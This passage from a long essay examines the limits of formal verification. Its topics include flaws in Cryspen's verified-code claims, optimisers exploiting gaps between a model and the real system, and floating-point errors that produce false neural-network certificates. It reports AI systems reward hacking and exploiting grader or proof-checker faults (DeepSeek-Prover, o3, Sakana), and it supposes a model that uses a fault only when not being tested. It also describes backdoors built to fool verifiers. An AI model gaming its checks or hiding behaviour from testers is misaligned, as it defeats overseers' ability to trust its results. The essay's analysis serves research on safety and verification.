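> libcrux specification: (0 + 1,664) / 2, rounded down, is 832.

The program uses the correct constant. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), the program also applies the transformation missing from the encryption specification. The multiplication error does not affect running software, because the processor performs the real multiplication. In a test suite that Symbolic Software (2026) published in March, libcrux passed 54 ML-KEM tests and failed none, although the suite skipped another 24.

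A proof checker should have detected the mismatch between a correct program and an incorrect specification, but Cryspen's build settings made it accept some modules without checking them. F\*, the language Cryspen used for these proofs, allows this so that developers can postpone slow or unfinished proofs. The settings skipped the module containing the false lemma by default, and Symbolic Software found no script in the project that turned on the full check. Cryspen's table of verification results still marked the module's correctness as proved, although a comment at the top of the file gave it a lower status.

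The multiplication error went undetected for a different reason. The checker never used the faulty definition and relied instead on unproved statements about how multiplication behaves. These statements describe ordinary multiplication, which the processor performs, so proofs that use them may still reach true conclusions. But the statements contradict the definition, and a proof system that contains a contradiction cannot be relied on to reject false claims.

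### Five types of boundary failure

Kobeissi sorts the thirteen faults into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises.

| Where the failure occurs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific instructions | On some processors they behave differently from the model used in the proofs |
| Code that calls verified functions | It omits a required check or handles an error badly |
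| Specification that is consistent but incomplete | It lacks a rule that real uses need, such as the unique signatures that some cryptocurrencies require |
| Code that joins verified functions together | It puts steps in the wrong order or uses the wrong variable |
| Specifications and proofs themselves | They contain errors that survive because the build skips the check |

The first four types appeared in the earlier cases. The fifth is more serious because it undermines the main reason for trusting a machine-checked proof. Ho and colleagues could accept proofs by AI agents only because the checker really had verified them.

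Kobeissi also examined the verified cryptographic code of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and found the same five types of failure, but the two organisations managed them differently. According to Red Sky Alliance, AWS describes its proofs as covering parts of its libraries, reruns them automatically whenever the code changes, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms.

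AWS's publications set out some narrow guarantees. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* explains that the proofs for one library cover only fixed input sizes, which the team chose to exercise every branch of the code. Slides from May 2026 on ML-KEM and ML-DSA code (Amazon Web Services, 2026) list 384 proofs for C code and 63 for assembly. The C proofs cover memory safety and type safety, which rule out certain kinds of crash and corruption. Only the assembly proofs are listed as covering functional correctness, meaning that the code computes the right answer. The ML-KEM project, mlkem-native, publishes a document on the scope, assumptions and risks of its proofs and asks readers to report any risks it has missed. AWS claims less for its C code than Cryspen claims for its verified modules, but users can find out exactly what AWS claims.

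### What Cryspen had claimed

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (5 February 2026) quotes Cryspen as saying that its library libcrux "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance". The post describes faults in unverified code.

Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that some of libcrux was not yet verified and that its guarantees extended only to the verified modules. He said the company had always described these limits to its users and had begun that week to make its documentation more precise. He acknowledged two recent faults, one of which he had introduced, and added that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". A Cryspen security advisory from the same day, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits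 Kobeissi with reporting two of the faults it lists as fixed.

That statement predates all four findings about specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software replied with the first three in a post also dated 12 February and published the fourth on 19 February. By 7 March, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) had added five more bugs in related projects and put the total at sixteen. Kobeissi's paper, last revised in June, discusses thirteen. Bhargavan later told *The Register* that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post strongly critical of Cryspen.

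Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cryspen sells verified software and Symbolic Software sells audits. If "verified code" means the instructions that users run, Bhargavan's sentence is consistent with the four later findings, because none of them makes libcrux compute a wrong answer. But he also wrote that Cryspen verifies all the code before accepting any change, and the build settings that Symbolic Software quotes left some modules unchecked. A customer who read that a module was verified would reasonably have assumed that a checker had accepted its proofs.

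### How typical these cases are

Bhargavan's post also contains some of the best long-term evidence about where faults occur. HACL\*, an older cryptographic library he helped build, consists of about 135,000 lines of C and assembly code generated from verified sources, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. Firefox and Linux use it. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found faults in the unverified C, which makes up just over 1% of the code.

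Faults probably cluster where verified code meets a disk, a network or a processor because the proof relies on a person's description of how that component behaves, which the checker does not verify. Verdi's developers, for example, assumed that a disk completes every operation it starts, and their proof was correct under that assumption. When one verified function calls another, the developer has to prove that the caller supplies what the called function needs, and a mismatch makes the proof fail.

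The statement that nobody has found faults in correctly verified code is partly true by definition, because people can always attribute a failure to the specification, the assumptions or the model, as Fonseca and colleagues did with the Verdi memory crash. Comparisons with unverified software are more informative. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in systems without proofs, and Csmith found optimiser bugs in compilers without proofs. The proofs were meant to prevent these kinds of bug, and the verified systems did not have them.

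A few well-known failures may not be representative of verified software in general. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) surveys 32 deployed systems, including aircraft software, a nuclear reactor's protection system, operating systems and compilers. The teams behind 22 of them reported that they had to rely on unverified elements, including standard components, parts of the verification tools and the code that connects a system to its surroundings. Some other teams avoided this by leaving out features they could not verify.

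Several of the surveyed projects had faults in the same places as the cases above. Manual inspection of Ironclad Apps, a set of secure network programs, revealed three bugs in its specifications, and the team also found a bug in the verification tools. For a driverless shuttle at a Paris airport, the team compared the formal model with the written requirements by hand and found some errors in the model.

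CoCon is a system for managing the review of academic papers. Its developers proved that its core does not reveal confidential information to people who lack permission to see it, then wrapped the core in an ordinary web interface. During the second conference that used CoCon, a bug was discovered in that interface that made privacy violations possible. The theorem about the core remained true, but the whole system lacked the property the developers had set out to guarantee.

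The survey also describes benefits. The teams behind Microsoft's Hyper-V, an AWS security library and CoCon all reported that verification exposed design errors or subtle bugs that their usual quality checks had missed. Four teams, three of them working on aviation or air traffic control, reported measurable cost savings. But members of 14 projects reported performance problems, such as slower programs or proof attempts that took a long time to fail.

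These results make it likely that verified systems normally depend on unverified parts, as the famous failures did. The results can't show what share of all faults occurs at boundaries, because Huang and colleagues did not test the systems or count their faults uniformly. They relied largely on what the developers had written, and developers mostly publish successes. Most of their information also concerns the first version of each system, and later changes can invalidate a proof. Their sample contains no machine-learning or AI software.

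## Why a system that searches differs from chance failure

People used WPA2 for more than a decade without noticing that devices could reinstall a key. The flaw became dangerous once two researchers had worked out how an attacker could trigger it on purpose. With AI systems, the system that the guarantee covers may itself be doing the searching. The argument that this matters goes as follows:

1. A guarantee holds for a model of a system, under stated assumptions.
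2. The real system departs from that model somewhere.
3. Accidents meet these departures at random, while an optimising process moves towards any departure that raises its score.
4. Capable AI systems search well.
5. Failure rates measured under ordinary use therefore do not bound failure rates under search.

The first premise follows from what a guarantee is, and close studies of verified systems give good evidence for the second. An optimising process here means anything that tries candidates, scores them and favours the ones that score well. Evolutionary algorithms and neural network training both do this. A trained model can also do it within a single task, by trying one approach after another.

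### One input in a billion

Suppose a program departs from its model on one input in a billion. A tester who runs it on a million random inputs has about a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A million clean tests justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million, but only for inputs chosen in the same random way. That bound doesn't apply when a process selects its inputs.

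How fast a search finds the departure depends on the feedback it gets. If every other input gets the same score, the search can only try inputs one by one, which takes about half a billion attempts on average. If scores improve as it gets closer, the search can be much faster. In the best case, each attempt rules out half of the remaining inputs, and 30 attempts are enough because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. Someone who can read the program's source code might need only one attempt.

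The ordinary failure rate can't establish that failures will be rare under search, though this doesn't mean they will be common. A proof gives stronger assurance than a random test because a search can find a failure despite the proof only through a weak specification, a false assumption or something the model leaves out.

### Evolved circuits

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) provides some of the clearest evidence that optimisation exploits such omissions. Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 logic cells and no clock. A string of 1,800 bits set what the cells did and how they connected, which allows about 10⁵⁴² configurations. The algorithm loaded each string in a population of 50 onto the real chip, measured how well the output separated the two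 tones, and bred the next generation mainly from the better performers. After 5,000 generations, or at most 250,000 trials, the best circuit appeared to do the task perfectly.

Engineers normally model such a chip as a network of gates whose signals are either 0 or 1. Thompson's circuit relied on physical effects that this model omits. He held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit needed several cells that had no wired path to the output. These cells probably affected the circuit through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. When he moved the best circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. The circuit also made errors when the chip was hotter or colder than it had been during evolution.

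*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. But some circuits got high scores without oscillating steadily, apparently by picking up and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. One group of circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, and others stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

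Both experiments depended on the scoring rule. Thompson's earlier attempts had failed because they scored only whether the output voltage was above or below a threshold, so small improvements did not raise the score. Layzell had a similar problem when he rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. He then rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give evolution somewhere to start. The new rule made the successful oscillators possible, but it also gave high scores to the radio receivers.

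### Test harnesses and proof checkers

Software optimisers can exploit the programs that grade them in much the same way. This is called reward hacking, which *EvilGenie* (2025) defines as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to speed up code for graphics chips. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, which outside analysts could not verify. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later statement that the system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, this fault let the system avoid the check that its code was correct.

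A proof checker is a much stricter grader, but optimisation can get around one too. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs in Lean. DeepSeek trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Lean has a small kernel that checks every step of a proof, and a front end that reads the file and reports problems. Rute (2025) explained on the Lean community's forum that at least three of the model's proofs had exploited a fault in the front end. Each contained an unproved gap, but Lean neither reported the gap nor sent the proof to the kernel. The kernel had no fault, and its guarantee still held for every proof it checked.

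The 7-billion-weight version of the model beat the 671-billion-weight version on some kinds of problem. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the smaller model may have learned to use the fault while the larger one had not. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), DeepSeek's revised paper gives results with the fault corrected.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. The evidence doesn't fully support this, since a loophole that training failed to find would usually leave no sign in the results. But their audit of about 10,000 formal problems shows that many loopholes exist. It found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, such as false theorems and theorems that hold only because their conditions can never be met. Some of the problem sets were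 copies of others, so 398 in 10,000 isn't an error rate.

General-purpose models also exploit their graders. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on its research-engineering tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* recounts that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the evaluation environment instead of doing the intended work. *EvilGenie* recorded explicit reward hacking by the coding agents OpenAI Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* found the same behaviour on realistic tasks that asked models to make software faster, whereas some experiments provoke it with contradictory tasks that cannot be completed without cheating.

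Reward hacking can also emerge quickly. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at Poolside in which the model's score on a coding benchmark rose by 20% over one weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. They found that the test environments still contained the projects' version history, which can include the fix that a model is supposed to write.

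### HAWK

Some assumptions are themselves claims about search. A digital signature scheme lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Its security proof usually assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, meaning that no feasible amount of computation will solve it. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Fehr and Huang, in *On the Quantum Security of HAWK*, proved a bound of this form:

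> Chance of forging a signature ≤ chance of solving one-more SVP + small terms

One-more SVP is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attacker receives the public key and some short vectors from the lattice, and must produce another short vector that is not a trivial variation on those. Fehr and Huang's proof turns any method of forging signatures into a method of solving this problem with a similar chance of success. So if nobody can solve the problem, nobody can forge signatures, except with the small probability that the extra terms allow.

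The proof remains valid even if the problem is easy, so it cannot establish its own assumption that the problem is hard. If the problem is easy, the right-hand side is large and the bound rules out very little. A separate proof of hardness would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. It would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Cryptographers instead rely on a record of failed attacks, but this is evidence only about the people who have tried and the methods they used.

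In 2024, Luo and colleagues found a symmetry of the lattice that broke one-more SVP as HAWK's designers had first defined it, and the designers amended the definition. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) argued that there were plausibly no other simple symmetries that would make the amended problem easy. They also showed that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of the underlying lattice could recover secret keys much faster. In May 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, kept HAWK in its competition for new signature schemes, but warned that a primary challenge would be to understand HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" (quoted in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026).

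Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a symmetry of this kind. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. The researcher was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records that HAWK's designers have since withdrawn the scheme.

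Anthropic says the attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, since the scheme would need keys twice as large to regain its former security. However, estimates of the computation the attack requires show the exponent falling by less than half. The estimate for HAWK-256 comes from Anthropic's announcement, and those for the larger versions come from *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026).

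| Version | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Attacking HAWK-512 now takes about four trillion times less computation than before but is still impractical. HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers published as a challenge, and Straznickas and Weis recovered one of its secret keys in a few hours on a single server.

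Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that the attack on HAWK applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The attack is therefore good evidence that AI systems search well. A benchmark with 191 code-breaking tasks provides broader evidence. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of its easier schemes and between six and twelve of its full-strength ones.

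The same search produced much less against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Claude Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a weakened version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still wholly impractical and does not work on the full cipher. Green expects public-key schemes such as HAWK to be more vulnerable than ciphers such as AES. Public-key schemes rely on problems with a convenient mathematical structure, which few people have studied in depth, whereas designers deliberately make ciphers messy and hard to analyze.

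### Objections to the argument

A system that can find a departure may have no reason to use it. Claude Mythos Preview looked for a weakness in HAWK because a researcher asked it to, and Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers before publishing it. This objection barely applies to an evolutionary algorithm or a reinforcement-learning run, because these processes keep whatever scores well. It applies much more to a trained model in use. Whether the model uses a departure it notices depends on the dispositions it acquired in training, and its skill at searching is little evidence of what those are.

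Many departures are also useless to an optimiser. If a fault crashes the program and a crash scores zero, optimisation will tend to avoid it, so a trained system may fail in that way less often than random inputs would suggest. The number of known departures is therefore a poor measure of the risk from search, because one that the system can reach and gains by using can matter more than a hundred others.

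Defenders have the same search tools, and HAWK shows their value. The attack on HAWK came to light before anyone had deployed the scheme, at a time when, as Green notes, the world is already replacing its public-key algorithms. But defenders also have to check what a search finds and then deploy a repair. The model found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

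Repairs can lag for much longer. In August 2026, more than a year after Lean's developers had fixed the front end, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reported that the same fault had let through a false proof by the smaller DeepSeek model, because the experiment was still running an old version of Lean. An audit caught the proof by using Lean to list the axioms it depended on. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend this check for all such evaluations, along with up-to-date versions of Lean.

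Verified code leaves fewer faults to find, so a determined search will concentrate on the unverified parts. The faults that fuzzing found in lean-zip were in unverified code, and DeepSeek's false proofs never reached the kernel. Verification therefore helps most when the unproved part is small enough for defenders to search thoroughly themselves.

### Blind optimisation and reasoning

There is strong evidence that optimisation finds useful departures when a process receives many scores. AI systems can also search well in programming, mathematics and code-breaking, where a computer can often check an attempt automatically. The evidence does not show how often a deployed model would look for a departure when nobody had asked it to and no score rewarded it.

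Thompson's algorithm contained no description of electromagnetic coupling and nothing to indicate that it was departing from anyone's model. Reinforcement learning can also exploit a fault without any description of it. Rute was unsure whether anyone had known about the Lean fault before DeepSeek's model found it, but the model did not need to understand the fault, only to trigger it by chance in some early attempts and earn a reward.

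Blind optimisation is relatively easy to catch, because it needs many graded attempts and tends to raise one score without raising others. Poolside noticed its problem this way. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies the same idea to thousands of runs with three frontier models, using a held-out set of real tasks to check whether an agent's improvements are genuine.

A model that reasons about its situation might not need many attempts, because it could read the grading program, recognise a fault and use it the first time. There would then be no series of rising scores to notice. If the model could also tell when it was being tested, it might use the fault only outside tests. There is less evidence for this kind of deliberate behaviour. *FATE* (2025), which presents a set of algebra problems, reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 once submitted a placeholder instead of a proof and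 commented, "This is admittedly cheating". The model could evidently describe its answer as illegitimate and still give it. But the placeholder did not rely on the hidden fault, and Lean normally reports such gaps, so the case doesn't show that the model had searched for a weakness in the checker.

Coding agents that exploit their tests are harder to classify. They can inspect their surroundings and run programs, so they may work out during a task how to fool its grading. They may also be repeating habits rewarded in training, and NIST warns evaluators that models may have had chances to learn such strategies there. In a new environment, a habit should carry over only if the grader resembles the old ones, while a model that reasons about how the grading works could exploit a fault unlike any it met in training.

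## Proofs about neural networks and the arithmetic that runs them

Nobody can fully specify a neural network that recognises stop signs, because nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. Researchers therefore usually prove a weaker property called local robustness, which means small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. Without it, changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image.

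A network N is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if it meets this condition:

> For every input x' within distance ε of x, N gives x' the same class as x.

Distance can mean the largest change to any single pixel value or the Euclidean distance, which combines the changes to all pixel values. Once the class of x is known, a reviewer can check each x' separately, so local robustness at x is a trace property and carries over to any refinement of the network.

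The program that runs on a chip is usually not a refinement of the network the verifier analysed. Most verifiers reason about equations over real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Chips round their results, so they can produce outputs that the equations rule out.

### Passing bounds through the layers

Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so a verifier can't try every x'. Instead, it starts with a range for each input number and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. If the original class always scores higher than every other class, the network is robust at x.

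Suppose a network has a single input, x = 0.5, and ε is 0.1, so x' lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Two units, a and b, each pass on x' unchanged, and the network outputs the first class whenever a − b + 0.15 is positive. Since a and b are always equal, the result is always 0.15 and the network is robust. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each unit treats a and b as if they could vary independently between 0.4 and 0.6. Its lower bound on the result is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.15 = −0.05, so the proof fails. If the verifier splits the input range at 0.5 and treats each half separately, the lower bound rises to 0.05 and the proof succeeds.

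Better verifiers also track how each unit depends on the input, so they can detect that a and b vary together. The tool α,β-CROWN combines this approach with splitting. It won the field's 2026 annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

A verifier is sound if every property it certifies holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Tracking ranges without splitting is sound but incomplete, as the example shows.

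Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studies a faster incomplete method. The margin m is the gap between the highest score and the score of a competing class. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the margin can change for each unit of distance the input moves. The method certifies x if, for every competing class,

> m > L × ε.

For example, if L is 2 and ε is 0.3, the margin must exceed 0.6. The check takes milliseconds, but L must cover the worst case anywhere in the input space, so the method fails to certify many inputs that are robust.

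### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

> (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
>
> (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

With real numbers, both lines would give 1. A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products, and the network's equations don't specify the order. The order depends on the software library and the chip, which often divide a long sum among many processors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) ran the first layer of a network in five ways offered by the PyTorch library and found that the methods usually rounded differently.

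A verifier is theoretically sound if its certificates are true of the network's equations, and practically sound if they are true of the network as deployed, including its rounding and order of operations. Verifiers also make rounding errors in their own calculations, which can undermine even theoretical soundness.

### False certificates

Jia and Rinard trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier designed to be complete. They then looked for false certificates, where the running network gave a different class to some image within the certified radius. They tried 32 images from each dataset with each of five methods of computing the network's output, and found false certificates in 82 of the 320 cases. One method, which is faster but numerically less accurate than the others, accounted for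 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard had adjusted the brightness of each of these images until MIPVerify only just certified it, so the images were not typical. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the adjusted ones. Its looser bounds kept it from making the same mistakes. But when Jia and Rinard also chose the network's weights, they obtained false certificates from CROWN too.

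Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed a network to mislead the verifier MIPVerify. They added a backdoor to an existing digit classifier, so that it gave a different answer whenever one corner pixel was slightly brighter than usual. The backdoor depended on a number that was present when the network ran but that rounding removed from the verifier's calculation. For every test image, the altered network misclassified either the image itself or one close to it, but MIPVerify reported this for only 4.38% of them, the same figure as for the original classifier.

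Zombori and colleagues also found a defence, which is to change every weight by a tiny random amount before verification. This permanently disabled the backdoor in about half of cases. In the other cases they tested, MIPVerify detected it for 76% to 98% of test images, depending on the size of the changes. The smallest changes did not affect the classifier's accuracy. But the defence targets one attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

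MIPVerify relies on a solver that rounds, whereas the certifier Murray examined calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof. The certifier's developers had stated that its results hold only if the network also runs in real arithmetic. Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers tested, so the slack in the certifier's cautious Lipschitz method does not always absorb the network's rounding errors. These false certificates occurred only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii, a search found no false certificates for test images.

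The result was different when Murray altered the weights so that large numbers almost cancelled out in real arithmetic but caused large rounding errors on a computer. The digit classifier's accuracy on test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. The search found 204 false certificates for one of the other two classifiers and 370 for the other, or 7.9% of that classifier's certificates.

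The computer running a network, rather than the input, can trigger a backdoor. Murray describes an attack triggered by the order of addition or the precision of the arithmetic. A network with such a backdoor could behave well on an inspector's machine and badly on a customer's. The attack's designers say that it provably misleads every theoretically sound verifier they know of, so none of them is sound in practice.

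The risk from rounding depends mainly on who chose the weights. For a company checking a network it trained in the normal way, Murray's search, which covered only three classifiers, suggests that rounding is unlikely to invalidate certificates at the usual radii. A regulator checking a network that someone else supplied has much more reason to worry, because the supplier may have looked for weights that exploit the difference between the arithmetic in the proof and the arithmetic on the chip.

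### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains certificates without analysing the network's layers. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and runs the network on all of them. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that wins the vote. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, the certified radius is

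> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For example, if σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. In practice, researchers estimate p from perhaps 100,000 noisy copies and use a cautious lower estimate, typically one with at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.

The proof works because the noisy copies of x overlap with those of a nearby input x', so the votes at the two points can't differ much. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that rounding can almost eliminate this overlap. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, the last few digits of the result can reveal something about the original value. For many small colour images, they could find a second image that differed by no more than 2/255 in any value. The chance that a noisy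 copy of the first image could also have come from the second was only about 2 in 10 million. A classifier that reacts to these last digits can therefore vote differently at x and at a point very close to it.

In an example with a single input number, the standard method certified a radius of 1.26, although the smoothed classifier gave a different answer for an input only 0.82 away. Voráček and Hein also constructed an image classifier that received certificates of radius 3 for each of 1,000 test images, although every image had a misclassified neighbour within distance 1.

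Their repair rounds the noisy pixels to whole brightness levels and draws these whole numbers directly from the right distribution, so the computer never adds floating-point noise to an image. The first example then gets a certified radius of 0.6, which is correct. Certifying a larger image from the ImageNet dataset took 8.67 seconds instead of 8.65 when they reused the same noise for every image, but 129 seconds when they generated fresh noise each time. Results for ordinary classifiers hardly changed. At one noise level, for example, the share certified at radius 0.5 went from 60.2% to 60.0%. This suggests the standard certificates for those classifiers were mostly right, although nobody had grounds to assume they were.

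Unlike the theorems behind most verifiers, the repaired method's theorem makes no assumption about how the network calculates its answers, so it also covers rounding inside the network. It requires only that the network process each noisy copy independently of the earlier ones. However, users have to run the network many thousands of times for each certified answer, and the noise makes the answers worse. In Voráček and Hein's tests on small photographs, the share of images certified at any radius fell from 88% with the least noise to 51% with the most.

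### Verifying the arithmetic that runs

For verifiers that do analyse the layers, one solution is to include rounding in the proof. Murray's new certifier requires the margin to exceed L × ε + E, where E bounds the total effect of rounding for any input within the radius. It rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had shown to be false, but its stricter condition certifies fewer inputs. Running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic to measure its actual rounding errors allows a smaller E and recovers some of the lost certificates.

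| Classifier | Certified assuming real arithmetic | Certified for 32-bit arithmetic | Certified for 32-bit arithmetic, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| Particle physics data | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
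| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

At 64 bits, allowing for rounding errors doesn't reduce the number of inputs the certifier approves, but at 16 bits the certifier approves none. This is a serious limitation for language models, which commonly run at 16 bits or fewer. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits. This should reduce rounding errors, but Murray's theory doesn't yet cover it. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that apply it do not.

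Another solution is to use whole numbers, which have the same sum in any order provided that nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that the program can round away small errors and match the verifier's results exactly. The most extreme version is a binarised network, in which weights or activations can only be +1 or −1.

These restrictions can reduce accuracy. The 2026 competition includes three binarised networks that recognise traffic signs. The two that keep some ordinary parameters (trained numbers such as weights) classify 95% and 96% of German signs correctly, while the one with only binary parameters classifies 82% correctly. That network also takes smaller images, so the binary parameters may explain only part of the difference. Integer methods also don't support some current designs. Voráček and Hein noted that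 an integer-only version of randomised smoothing did not cover some modern architectures, including transformers, which today's language models use.

An operator can also fix the software, the hardware and the order of operations, then verify that exact arrangement. The competition's organisers had to do part of this to judge its results. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke a problem's limits by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. In 2026, they required a counterexample's inputs to meet the limits exactly and recalculated its outputs with fixed versions of the software. A counterexample whose output fell short of the required violation by up to 0.0001 still earned full points, but it no longer counted against a verifier that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that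 the fixed software also rounds, so it may disagree with the real-number equations that many verifiers assume.

Fixing the environment makes results repeatable, but the operator may have to give up faster ways of calculating and needs a new certificate after changing the chip or library. The operator must also control the order in which numbers are added, which servers running language models often vary.

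### How large the verified networks are

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems in 2025. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 30 sets of problems, with 553 networks in all. The networks differ greatly in size, and so do the properties that the verifiers try to prove.

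| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence vectors gets the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about the turns it advises |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Image generators, each joined to a checking network | 500,000 to 68 million | The distance to a car in the generated image matches the request |
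| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same after changes to between one pixel and the whole image |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to change. The α,β-CROWN team supplied two vision transformers with only two or three layers because vision transformers are hard to verify, and the two models classify only about 60% of test images correctly. A language model with 70 billion parameters has nearly a million times as many as the larger of the two. Murray notes that Lipschitz methods now work on models with billions of parameters, but most of these methods assume real-number arithmetic.

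Verification still fails on many inputs, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. In one set of tests on small photographs, a network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it was both correct and robust to changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value on 66.0%. In the test with changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified only 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it correct and robust on 35.5%. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 problems.

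Verifiers are part of the trusted computing base, and they can have bugs. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers, and it awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote the 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck's high score under these rules is good evidence that it is reliable on problems of this kind, but it does not prove that the verifier is sound.

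### From one input to a language model

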